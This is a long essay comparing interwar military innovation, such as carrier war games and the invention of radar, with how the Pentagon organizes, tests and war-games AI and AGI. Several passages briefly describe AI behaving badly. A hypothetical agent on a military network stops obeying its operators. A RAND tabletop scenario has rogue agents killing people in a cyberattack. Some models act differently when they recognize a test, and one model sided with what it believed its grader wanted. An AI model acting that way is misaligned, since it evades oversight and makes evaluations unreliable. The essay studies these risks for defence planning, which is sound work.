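Stephen Rosen's argument about promotion explains why the 1926 law mattered so much. Winning a debate about the future of war changes little if the officers who practice the new methods retire before reaching senior rank. Young officers also avoid specialties that don't lead to promotion. A military therefore needs a way for its specialists to reach the ranks that control forces and money, and Rosen concludes that peacetime innovation takes about as long as a new generation of officers needs to reach them. The navy saved some time by retraining captains such as King.

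This lesson is hard to apply to AGI. Congress could reserve carrier commands for aviators because each carrier had one captain. A specialist who improves the AI that a hundred headquarters use has no obvious equivalent post. The department has not finished identifying its AI specialists. GAO, the congressional watchdog, told it to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 but wanted more money to finish, and as of September 2025 it had not updated GAO further.

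The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 may be a better precedent. It generally required officers to serve in a joint assignment, alongside the other services, before they could become generals or admirals. No branch owned joint work, but officers took it seriously because their promotion depended on it. Congress could similarly require future commanders to have led a staff that used AI for real work. They would have to do this more than once, though, because experience with AI models goes out of date quickly.

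### The Pentagon's AI office

The Department of Defense's closest equivalent to a Bureau of Aeronautics for AI has changed its name and reporting line since 2018. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) recounts that it began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was under the department's chief information officer and was ordered to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In 2022 the department replaced the center with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who later negotiated with Anthropic.

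Critics saw the move as a demotion. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the center, said it would signal to the force that AI "isn't a priority". An official who reports to the deputy secretary can ask him to settle a dispute with the army or the navy, while one who reports to an under secretary has to go through someone with other programs to protect. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, had also once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly thought this had reduced its influence. Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

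Supporters replied that the move put AI research, engineering and use in the field under one person. Feinberg's memo also promised clearer long-term funding for the department's shared AI platforms. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy head, says the change created an opportunity to work much faster. Mapes was defending his own office, but the department did replace Claude in about seven months under Michael. However, the president had ordered the replacement, which would probably have sped up the office's work wherever it was placed in the department.

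Both sides may make too much of the reporting line. In 2024, when the office still reported to the deputy secretary, the DoD inspector general found that it was late with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. As a result, others in the department did not clearly understand its role and confused it with that of the chief information officer. The office now reports to Michael, and Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reports GAO's finding that he has little guarantee that the research the services pay for matches his priorities. Moffett worked inside the service that owned the ships and promoted the officers, whereas the AI office has to persuade services that have their own money and promotion boards, whoever its head reports to.

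Moffett also kept his job for nearly twelve years, while the AI office has had at least four chiefs since 2022. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), existing programs continue. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the new name did not give the office responsibility for AGI.

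The rebrand made it harder for outsiders to see who is responsible for what. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's new website listed only two officials, its chief, Cameron Stanley, and Mapes. The department would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, its main AI software for commanders, and an anonymous source said that several other senior posts were empty. An office can have clear internal responsibilities without publishing them, but a unit that depends on Maven needs to know who is responsible for it.

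### Empty posts and a council that stopped meeting

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, closely examined this office's work on "Responsible AI," the department's program for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO calls the program federated, meaning that the central office writes the guidance and the services and defense agencies carry it out. The department had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, which would be hard to run from one office.

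A federated program needs a center that keeps its parts in touch, and this program's center often didn't. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarizes GAO's findings. As of February 2026, the office had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while it reorganized after the 2025 move. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The air force, for instance, had difficulty finding out what others were doing while it was building its own oversight structure.

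The council has since met again, but it still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse a second time. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

These figures describe a safety program, not the whole AI office, and the posts may be empty partly by choice, since Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. But the department authorized the ten posts in 2023, so the figures show that it can assign a mission on paper and leave most of the jobs unfilled for years.

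### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has assigned AGI to a committee. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the AI office.

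The committee has to do six things:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI
- analyze which technologies could lead to AGI, and over what time
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI
- work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, training and resources
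- develop a strategy for using it with suitable safeguards, including ways for people to override it
- prepare defenses against an adversary's use of it

The panel must meet at least once every three months and send Congress a report, with a public version, by January 31, 2027. Its mandate ends on December 31, 2027. Senator Mike Rounds called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the bill that first proposed it, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). Congress removed AGI from the name but kept it in the panel's duties, without defining the term.

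Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the department had set up the committee on time or held its first meeting. The department doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they didn't happen. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he wanted the committee to examine China's AI security practices and what sabotage of frontier models might look like.

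The committee is powerful on paper because its members control most of the department's money and people, but it has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that busy members may send subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle a dispute between services. They also note that the department has used such committees before to get work moving on software and autonomous systems. The interwar US Navy had a similar body in its General Board, a panel of senior admirals that recommended developing fleet aviation as early as 1919. Its advice helped, but the Navy also needed a bureau to buy the aircraft and a law to change officers' careers.

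### A command for drones

The department is following the interwar lesson much more closely with drones. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is to have "service-like authorities", and that each service is to create specialties and career paths for operators of autonomous systems. Myers and Tucker (2026) add in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command. Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a four-star command for robot warfare in June.

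In a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the command's planners promised the services instructions on robotics careers by December 4 and a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. They want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Two things that Moffett had are still uncertain for the command. Congress has to authorize it, and Myers (2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*) reports that its first money depends on a budget bill that may not pass. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, much as the War Department did with the Armored Force in 1940.

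Drones suit this approach because they are platforms, and a drone specialist can command a drone unit. The plan may fail for other reasons, but mission ownership suits drones about as well as it suited carrier aircraft. An AI command would have a much less clearly defined job.

| Organization | Task | Budget | Authority | Career posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Aeronautics, from 1926 | Naval aircraft | Its own | Strong over aircraft, weaker over ships and officers | Carriers and air stations |
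| British carrier aviation, 1924 to 1937 | Shared by navy and air force | Navy paid, air force procured | Divided | Poor prospects in either service |
| US infantry, for tanks, 1920 to 1940 | Helping riflemen | Its own, but small | Nearly complete | Infantry careers |
| Super Intelligence Office | AI policy and shared tools | For shared tools | Guidance that others carry out | None reserved |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Planning for AGI | None | Only through its members | None |
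| Autonomous Warfare Command (planned) | Drones and robots | Uncertain | "Service-like", if Congress agrees | New specialties planned |

### Whether AI can have one owner

A single AI command has attractions. It could hire scarce experts, negotiate with frontier developers on behalf of the whole department and defend its budget before Congress. The secretary would also know whom to ask about AGI. When the job is spread over many offices, each can reasonably assume that another is handling it.

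People use AI in nearly everything a military does. A command that owned all of it would have to run the drafting of orders, the analysis of satellite images and the ordering of spare parts, but the people who know those jobs work elsewhere. Britain tried something like this when it gave the Royal Air Force almost everything that flew. Grouping aircraft by technology worked well for air defense but badly for carriers, where flying was part of the navy's mission. AI has more uses than aircraft did, so an AI command would have this problem in many more areas.

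The alternative is to assign responsibility for AI by mission. Cyber Command would be responsible for using AI to defend military networks, for example, and intelligence agencies for warning about foreign AI. Each organization would have a definite problem and could tell whether it was getting better at solving it. Armies generally handled electricity this way. The US Army gave telephones and radio to its Signal Corps and searchlights to its engineers, and put no one in charge of electricity as a whole.

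Ownership by mission can leave gaps in testing, however. Ten organizations may each pay to test the same model, or each assume that another has done it, and a small one may not be able to afford good tests. Shared infrastructure can solve much of this problem. GenAI.mil already provides some of it, and a task force helps units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, learn to use its tools, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). A central office is the natural owner of computing power, contracts, security approvals and basic tests. But it would tend to judge itself by how many people log in, which is a poor measure of whether a brigade fights better.

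Some jobs also exist only because AGI might arrive, so no existing mission includes them. A central office could take these on, or the secretary could assign each to the organization with the most to lose if nobody did it.

The best arrangement probably combines a central office for whatever everyone shares with a named owner for each mission. This resembles the federated design GAO described, whose failures came mostly from unfilled posts and meetings that didn't happen. An AI command with 30 percent of its staff would also fail.

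### Missions without a clear owner

If an AI agent on a military network stopped obeying its operators, several organizations would each have part of the response. Cyber Command defends networks, the Super Intelligence Office runs shared tools, and the developer understands the model best. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force of that name has told AI companies to report incidents. The steering committee has to study how people can override AI. Both steps are useful, but neither settles who may order an immediate shutdown when the agent also runs a supply system that troops need. A service can ground an aircraft type after a crash, but it is unclear who below the secretary could suspend a model that every service uses.

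*Warning about American models.* Intelligence agencies watch foreign AI projects, but the first system that disrupts a war plan could easily come from a company in California. The National Security Agency has early access only to models with strong cyber skills. The steering committee must forecast the path to AGI, but it is badly placed to give warning because it meets only four times a year, and its mandate ends in 2027.

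*Testing powerful systems with few users.* In section 1533 of the same defense act, Congress told the head of the AI office to lead a team to assess the department's major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that the definition of a major system covers only those with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research. A planning cell of thirty people might have the department's most capable model and still fall outside the definition. The first assessments aren't due until January 2028, about two years after the law passed. If METR's trend holds, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow a hundredfold in that time.

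Many plans assume that AI can't do certain things, such as help an attacker quickly find a flaw in a weapon's software. Planners can revise their own plans, but nobody clearly has the job of finding every plan that a new model has made unsafe. That job would require access to both secret plans from several commands and recent AI test results, and people seldom have both.

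## What exercises and tests can show

Recent test results would help planners only if doing well in a test meant doing well in war. The historian Michael Howard compared peacetime soldiers to a surgeon who stops operating, spends twenty or thirty years reading books and practicing on rubber dummies, and then goes back to real patients. Murray cites the comparison and adds that military leaders always get part of the next war wrong, but can hope to get less of it wrong than their opponents.

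The interwar US Navy did fairly well by that standard. It learned about carriers through a cycle of war games, exercises at sea, open criticism, and changes to ships and doctrine. People who want the Pentagon to experiment more with AI often have this cycle in mind.

### Games at Newport and exercises at sea

The war games began before the U.S. Navy had a carrier. In February 1921, a year before the Langley entered service, a congressman asked Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College in Newport, whether many officers shared his faith in aircraft. Sims planned to split the college in two, give one half a fleet strong in carriers and the other a battleship fleet, and "play the thing out" (Horwood and Price 2021, *'A Fundamental Weapon'*). He added that he could answer only after the college had decided on the rules. Those rules had to set the chance that torpedo planes would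 sink a battleship, which was very difficult because nobody had ever fought such a battle.

The college used the best information it could find. It asked naval intelligence for British records of torpedo-plane trials, and it kept updating the strength, speed and guns of the model ships. Games were cheap, and students could fight the Japanese fleet in Japanese waters, which the real navy could not do in peacetime.

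The naval analyst Norman Friedman, writing for the Hoover Institution, describes two purposes of the games. One was to teach officers who were not fliers what aircraft could do. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded carriers at Midway, learned this way. The other was research. The college advised on the design of carriers and cruisers, and its comments on the 1933 "Big Game," the month-long contest that ended each year's course, led the navy to revise its plan for a Pacific war. At Britain's Royal Naval College, students in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game.

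Historians disagree about how much the games mattered. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) thinks their contribution was enormous and perhaps decisive, while some earlier scholars were less impressed. Admiral Chester Nimitz, a Naval War College graduate, said in 1960 that only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise. This is weak evidence, since after a war it is easy to believe you had expected what happened.

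The navy used the Fleet Problems to learn what a game could not show, such as whether a real ship could launch its planes before dawn or find an enemy in fog. *To train the fleet for war* (Nofi, 2010) examines each of these 21 large exercises, which ran from 1923 to 1940 and could involve hundreds of ships. The commanders on each side made their own plans, and umpires ruled on who had hit whom. The first four exercises had no real carrier (MacDonald, *Flattops in the War Games*). After the Langley joined in 1925, it often stood in for a much larger carrier force, according to The Tides of History's *Book Review To Train the Fleet for War by Albert Nofi* (2020).

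Each exercise ended with a critique that usually lasted several days, with up to several hundred officers attending. MacDonald's *Last of the Fleet Problems* shows that many of the recommendations were very specific. In 1930 officers asked for larger scouting squadrons, scout planes with much longer range, and permanent groups of one carrier with cruisers and destroyers that would train together. In 1931 they concluded that a carrier needed at least two cruisers and two destroyers as escorts, and that the group's commander should sail in the carrier. After the 1934 exercise, the fleet's commander in chief said that at least three quarters of carrier planes should be able to carry 500- or 1,000-pound bombs, because planes with 100-pound bombs had become nearly useless. But MacDonald finds nothing in the exercises of 1935 and 1936 that changed how the navy designed or used carriers.

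### The raid on the Panama Canal

The most famous exercise, Fleet Problem IX, took place in January 1929. A Black fleet under Admiral William Pratt, with the new carrier Saratoga, had to disable the Panama Canal, and a Blue fleet with her sister ship, the Lexington, had to defend it. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, Pratt planned to bring a whole striking force around by the south, but budget cuts had left too little fuel for all of its destroyers. Joseph Reeves, who had made the Langley much more productive, suggested sending the Saratoga with a single cruiser instead, so the budget cuts helped bring about the navy's first independent carrier raid.

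Before dawn on January 26, the Saratoga began launching about 70 planes from 140 miles away, though Time's *Army Navy Canal Destroyed* reported 45. The planes took the defenders completely by surprise, and the umpires ruled the locks destroyed.

The umpires' other rulings concealed how badly the carriers had fared. Blue battleships "sank" the Saratoga in fog soon after the launch, and a submarine then "sank" her again, but the umpires let her carry on. The day before, Black battleships had come out of a squall 15 miles from the Lexington and opened fire. She should have counted as sunk too, but the umpires wanted to keep her in the exercise, so they called her heavily damaged and cut her speed to 18 knots. On a strict count, the navy had lost both of its big carriers in two days. These rulings made sense for training, since the crew of a sunk carrier would get no more practice that week,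 but they made the exercise a poor guide to how long a carrier would survive.

The short range of 1929 aircraft also affected the result. It forced Reeves to come close to the coast, where the battleships found him, and several planes ran so low on fuel that they had to land and "surrender." Longer-range planes might have kept the Saratoga out of danger. But the defenders had no radar, which would soon make such a surprise harder to achieve. The planes dropped no live bombs on the locks, so the umpires had to estimate the damage.

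Senior officers drew different conclusions from the exercise. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the US Fleet, spent half his report on aviation and worried that the carriers had so often been in great danger. Pratt thought closing the canal was worth losing a carrier. The exercise supported both views, since it showed that a carrier could strike a valuable target alone but might be lost doing so.

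Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, argues that the navy learned less from the Fleet Problems than their reputation suggests. Official reports dwelt on what had gone wrong, and in 1939 Ernest King still warned against using carriers for sustained attacks. As late as the spring of 1943, the navy had no definitive guidance on how several carriers should operate together, probably because it had only a few to divide between the two sides in the exercises. Admiral Harry Yarnell noted after the 1932 exercise that when each side had one carrier, its main aim was always to sink the other's. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that in 1930 the Lexington's planes put both opposing carriers out of action within twenty minutes. Officers learned to strike first, which proved valuable at Midway, but they had less practice coordinating a group of carriers.

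### Britain's Experimental Mechanized Force

The British army also ran serious trials. In 1927 it assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force on Salisbury Plain, one of the first formations to combine tanks with motorized infantry, artillery and engineers. J. F. C. Fuller was the obvious commander, but he withdrew in a dispute over the post's other duties, and the army chose an infantry officer, R. J. Collins. In that summer's exercises the force outmaneuvered a larger body of infantry and horse cavalry. It also had trouble staying together, because its vehicles traveled at very different speeds and few had radios.

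The army broke up the force after the 1928 season. The trials had taken place in the command of General Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, who thought they were hurting the morale of the cavalry and infantry. He wanted to use the new machines to improve existing units.

The trials could not settle this dispute, and more trials of the same kind would not have settled it either. They had shown that a mechanized force could beat an older one on a plain in southern England, but the army had not agreed on what such a force was for. The government assumed there would be no major war for ten years, and much of the army's work was policing an empire, where a brigade of tanks had limited use.

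The effort still had some effect. Charles Broad drew on it for a 1929 army manual on armored formations, and the US secretary of war, Dwight Davis, was impressed enough to order an American version. In 1934 the British army formed a permanent tank brigade with the approval of Montgomery-Massingberd, by then the army's chief.

### Four conditions for an informative trial

The American trials were more useful than the British ones because the equipment stayed much the same between trial and war, the opponent and theater were defined, people could see the outcomes, and the results reached the officers who set budgets. Current military uses of AI meet these conditions unevenly.

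| Condition | US carrier exercises | Experimental Mechanized Force | AI for network defense | AI for campaign planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same equipment in trial and use | Mostly: ships lasted, aircraft changed | Partly | No, but tests are cheap to repeat | No, and good tests are slow |
| Defined opponent and theater | Japan, in the Pacific | None agreed | Usually | Sometimes |
| Visible outcomes | Mostly, with umpires' estimates | Yes, on the exercise ground | Often | Rarely |
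| Results reach those who set budgets | Yes | Yes, but they disagreed about the purpose | Cyber Command has its own AI budget | No single owner |

A trial can mislead if the equipment tested differs even slightly from the equipment used in combat. When the navy tested how deep its new Mark 14 torpedo ran, it used practice heads that were lighter than the real warhead. In 1942, submarine crews found that live torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep and often passed under their targets. With AI, the differences are usually much larger. Developers replace their models within months, and changing the instructions or tools given to the same model can change the result.

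AI tests have a big advantage over fleet exercises because they are much easier to repeat. The navy ran Fleet Problem IX once, at great expense, and six men drowned. A cyber unit can send an AI agent against the same practice network a thousand times and repeat the test the day a new model arrives. Repetition helps a great deal when a computer can score the outcome, but much less when experienced officers have to read each answer.

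The interwar navy knew whom it would probably fight and where. Russell (2021), in *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, calls this knowledge a luxury and argues that today's navy could use large free-play exercises in the same way to prepare for a war with China. The Army Air Corps had no specific opponent in mind when it developed its theory of bombing, and Murray adds that it could not really test the theory before the war.

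A military can define an opponent for some AI uses, such as defending a network against known Chinese hacking methods. But the same model is used for many different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For AGI as a whole, it isn't clear whether the opponent to plan for is a state, a criminal with a commercial model, or an AI system that nobody controls.

Everyone at the canal could see planes over the locks, but a dramatic result can still be uninformative. In 1921 Billy Mitchell's bombers sank the captured German battleship Ostfriesland in front of the press. The navy already accepted that a big enough bomb could sink a ship. It wanted to know how much damage each kind of bomb did and whether planes could find and hit a moving ship. Horwood and Price describe how Mitchell kept bombing past an agreed point, so nobody could inspect the damage. A less famous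 navy test on the old battleship Indiana had measured the effects of explosions and, separately, how often dummy bombs hit. An impressive AI demonstration can be uninformative in the same way as Mitchell's if nobody records how many attempts it took or what help the model had.

Evaluators can usually tell whether an AI agent broke into a practice network, but the quality of a campaign plan is a matter of opinion, and a test may reward plans that evaluators like. Some AI systems also act differently when they recognize a test, whereas observation did not change how fast a battleship sank. Højmark and colleagues found in July 2026 that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. A military may also have no access to the unreleased models it most needs to test.

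In the interwar navy, the results of exercises and games reached the people who set budgets. Pratt, who had sent the Saratoga to the canal, became chief of naval operations in 1930. The navy's War Plans Division accepted only officers who had been through the Newport games. Pratt and these officers could act on what they had seen without waiting for a report.

Wide attention to an exercise does not guarantee that people will draw the right conclusion from it. Congress also heard about this one, but not quite as a lesson about carriers. Time reported that the raid had boosted the navy's cruiser program, then before Congress, and a proposal for a second canal, through Nicaragua. In February 1929 Congress authorized fifteen cruisers and one carrier, the Ranger.

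The Pentagon's current war games often do not meet this last condition. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the department has no common way to turn lessons from games into policy. The group has reason to stress such faults because it wants Congress to fund a simulation center. But the center would not help much either if its reports went to people with no power over budgets.

### What Congress has ordered

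Section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 is the main attempt to give the department a common way to test AI. It calls for an assessment team whose main job, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), is to write one framework for the whole department. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and "time periods for validating" models. The law set deadlines of June 2026 for creating the team and June 2027 for finishing the framework.

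Several parts of the law suit a technology with many uses. The team must match the depth of an assessment to the risk of each use, so a tool that drafts memos need not pass the same tests as one that picks targets. The secretary must also choose organizations to lead in particular areas, partly for their expertise and their ability to set standards. People who know logistics could therefore judge an AI tool for logistics. The secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each milestone, so the results should reach at least some of the people who control funding.

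The timetable is the weak point. A framework that takes a year and a half to write will be useful only if it describes how to test a model and leaves the test questions easy to replace. The team could also use the required validation periods to give each result an expiry date and to require a new test whenever a supplier changes the model.

According to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1534 creates a task force to build AI "sandboxes," isolated computing environments where people can develop AI, train with it and try it out. A sandbox gives a unit some of the freedom that Reeves had on the Langley, because a failed experiment cannot damage a working network. But an agent that behaves well on made-up data may behave differently when it can reach real mailboxes and supply systems,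 so a unit would still need a cautious trial on a live network before relying on it. A sandbox is also limited to the models that developers agree to supply.

The same act requires tabletop exercises that compare different ways of commanding cyber operations, which is a test of an organization. A war game that the army's cyber command held with technology companies in May 2026 shows why such tests are worth doing. Breaking Defense reports that the command's leader, General Eubank, told reporters he had written down 19 lessons, none of which was a product. The biggest was that the command had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents, including when an agent might act without waiting for a person. Testing the agents more thoroughly would inform that decision, but someone with authority would still have to make it.

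### Rehearsing for a system that does not exist

Officials can practice what they would do if AGI arrived, though nobody can yet test AGI itself in a sandbox. RAND has run the best-known series of these exercises. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations, and published reports cover several groups of them in detail.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the president, with a facilitator as national security adviser. It requires no preparation and is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players discuss a crisis, learn how it has developed and discuss it again. Notetakers record which questions the group's decisions depended on and what capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

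RAND ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times in 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

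All four groups spent much of their time on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, players wanted to prepare for war near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they wanted a way to identify the source of an attack quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Every group wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively but doubted that the government could do it.

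This last finding is about today's government, so officials can check it before AGI arrives by finding out whether anyone has a list of the most vulnerable systems and a working arrangement with the companies that run them. The players' doubts are only a reason to check, since two thirds of the players were not officials and might not have known about existing plans.

The exercise cannot show what a rogue AI would do. Players wanted an analysis of the agents' motives, but the designers had no real system to base one on. The designers also wrote the second turn in advance, so rogue agents turn out to be behind the attack whatever the players decide in the first. In a Fleet Problem, by contrast, one side could disrupt the other's plan, and Reeves could try something the defenders had not prepared for. Smith and colleagues propose varying later runs, for instance by letting players identify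 an attacker quickly, to see whether that helps. Such comparisons would make the exercises more like Sims's plan to play a carrier fleet against a battleship fleet.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a second scenario, "Two Moonshots," which deals more directly with whether AGI has arrived. In it, China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have reached it already. Players found that they needed to judge whether such technical claims were true. Their advice depended on what they took AGI to be and on whether they thought the first country to get it would keep a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. Officials could settle part of this disagreement beforehand by agreeing on which test results would count as evidence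 for such a claim.

The other published exercises cover more specific dangers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants for *Infinite Potential*, about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural epidemic. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. The ministers had some influence over the government-backed model that criminals misused first, but none over an equally capable open-weight model that appeared later.

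Running a scenario many times shows which concerns come up regularly, but it does not make the scenario more likely. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. If ten groups all worry about the same virus, that tells us how officials and experts think, but not whether AI can design such a virus.

The Newport games are the interwar model for this kind of rehearsal, because officers there commanded carrier fleets that the navy did not have. The Langley's trials, the Indiana explosions and the better parts of the Fleet Problems are models for testing a system. The navy could use rehearsals and tests to correct each other. Officers at Newport knew roughly what a carrier was, since Britain already had several, and after a few years they could compare their rules with what real ships and planes did. The designers of an AGI exercise have no comparable system to learn from.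 They could partly make up for this by having a current AI model play the attacker and changing the rules between sessions to assume different gains in its capability.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest equivalent to a Langley for learning about the most advanced systems is inside the developers' own offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to its employees' and compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

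These evaluators may see a dangerous ability before the public does, which no test in a Pentagon sandbox can offer. But they do not work for the military, and most of them would not know its war plans. The interwar navy's own inspectors in aircraft factories reported to the navy. The department would learn mainly what the new evaluators publish, after any redactions by the companies. The arrangement would be much more useful to planners if a few evaluators had security clearances and the companies' permission to brief defense officials privately.

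### What an AGI exercise should record

An exercise about AGI will usually mix real systems with imagined ones, as the early Fleet Problems did, and a later reader must be able to tell them apart. The record should include at least:

- the exact version of any real model, with its instructions, tools, permissions and human helpers
- every ability that the designers assumed an imagined system would have, and their reasons
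- the rules for judging outcomes, written beforehand, and each time an umpire set one aside to keep the exercise going
- what each player knew when making a decision, how long it took and what would have changed it
- which decisions stayed the same when the designers changed their assumptions about AGI
- the date or event after which someone should repeat the exercise

Exercise results should be read with the umpires' exceptions in mind. In Fleet Problem IX, the Saratoga finished the exercise despite being "sunk" twice, so anyone who knew only that she finished would have been misled. An AGI exercise could mislead in a similar way if the facilitator restored a compromised network so that the players could keep talking.

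The record should also name who must act on each finding and set a date for checking what that person did. In 1938 planes from the Saratoga "bombed" Pearl Harbor and the airfields around it in another Fleet Problem. MacDonald notes that a joint exercise in 1940 pointed to the need for the army and navy to cooperate more closely in defending Hawaii. In December 1941 there was still no single commander there with authority over both services.

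## Bringing scientists and military users together

Naval officers could run the Fleet Problems largely by themselves because they knew ships and were learning about aircraft firsthand. The Royal Air Force could not have worked out how to use radar by itself. In 1935 hardly any officer knew enough about radio to say what it might detect, and the physicists who did know had never guided a fighter to a bomber, so the two groups had to work out together how to use radar. This is an example of scientist integration, in which researchers and military users work on a shared operational problem with access to each other's information.

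### From a death ray to Daventry

In 1928 a committee of the British services' own scientific advisers studied how to detect bombers. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) records that they thought listening for the engines was the only method with any hope of success. Six years later A. P. Rowe, a scientist at the ministry, reviewed its work on air defense and found very little real research. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, he warned his director, Harry Wimperis, that Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years unless science came up with something new. Wimperis persuaded the ministry to appoint a committee under Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935.

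The committee's outside members knew more about war than most professors did. Tizard, a chemist who headed Imperial College, had been a test pilot in the First World War. The physiologist A. V. Hill had run experiments on anti-aircraft gunnery, and the physicist Patrick Blackett had fought at Jutland as a naval officer.

Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the radio department of the National Physical Laboratory, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt gave the calculation to Arnold Wilkins, who found that such a "death ray" would need far too much power. But Wilkins remembered that Post Office engineers had complained that passing aircraft disturbed their reception. Watson-Watt therefore told the committee that radio might detect bombers, though it would not destroy them, a suggestion that a company with a contract to develop death rays would have had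 less reason to make.

Hugh Dowding wanted a demonstration before he spent any money. On February 26, 1935, Rowe joined Watson-Watt and Wilkins in the field near Daventry and watched the bomber's echo on their screen. What he saw remained secret, but the next day a minister told the House of Commons who sat on the committee and that all but Wimperis came from outside the government (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 February 1935 vol 298 cc1117-8*, 1935).

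The Treasury approved £12,300 for the first year. In May a small team moved to a disused airfield at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, near an experimental air station that could supply aircraft to detect. By the end of July, six months after the committee's first meeting, the team could detect known aircraft at up to 39 miles.

### Practicing without radar at Biggin Hill

As a former pilot, Tizard knew that detecting a bomber would not by itself bring a fighter to it. In July 1936 he asked the air staff for trials to find out how long a fighter would take to intercept a bomber if controllers learned its approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. In *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, Campbell recounts that Sholto Douglas, Campbell's father and the staff officer who organized the trials, wrote to the local commander the next day. Flying began at Biggin Hill, south of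 London, on August 5.

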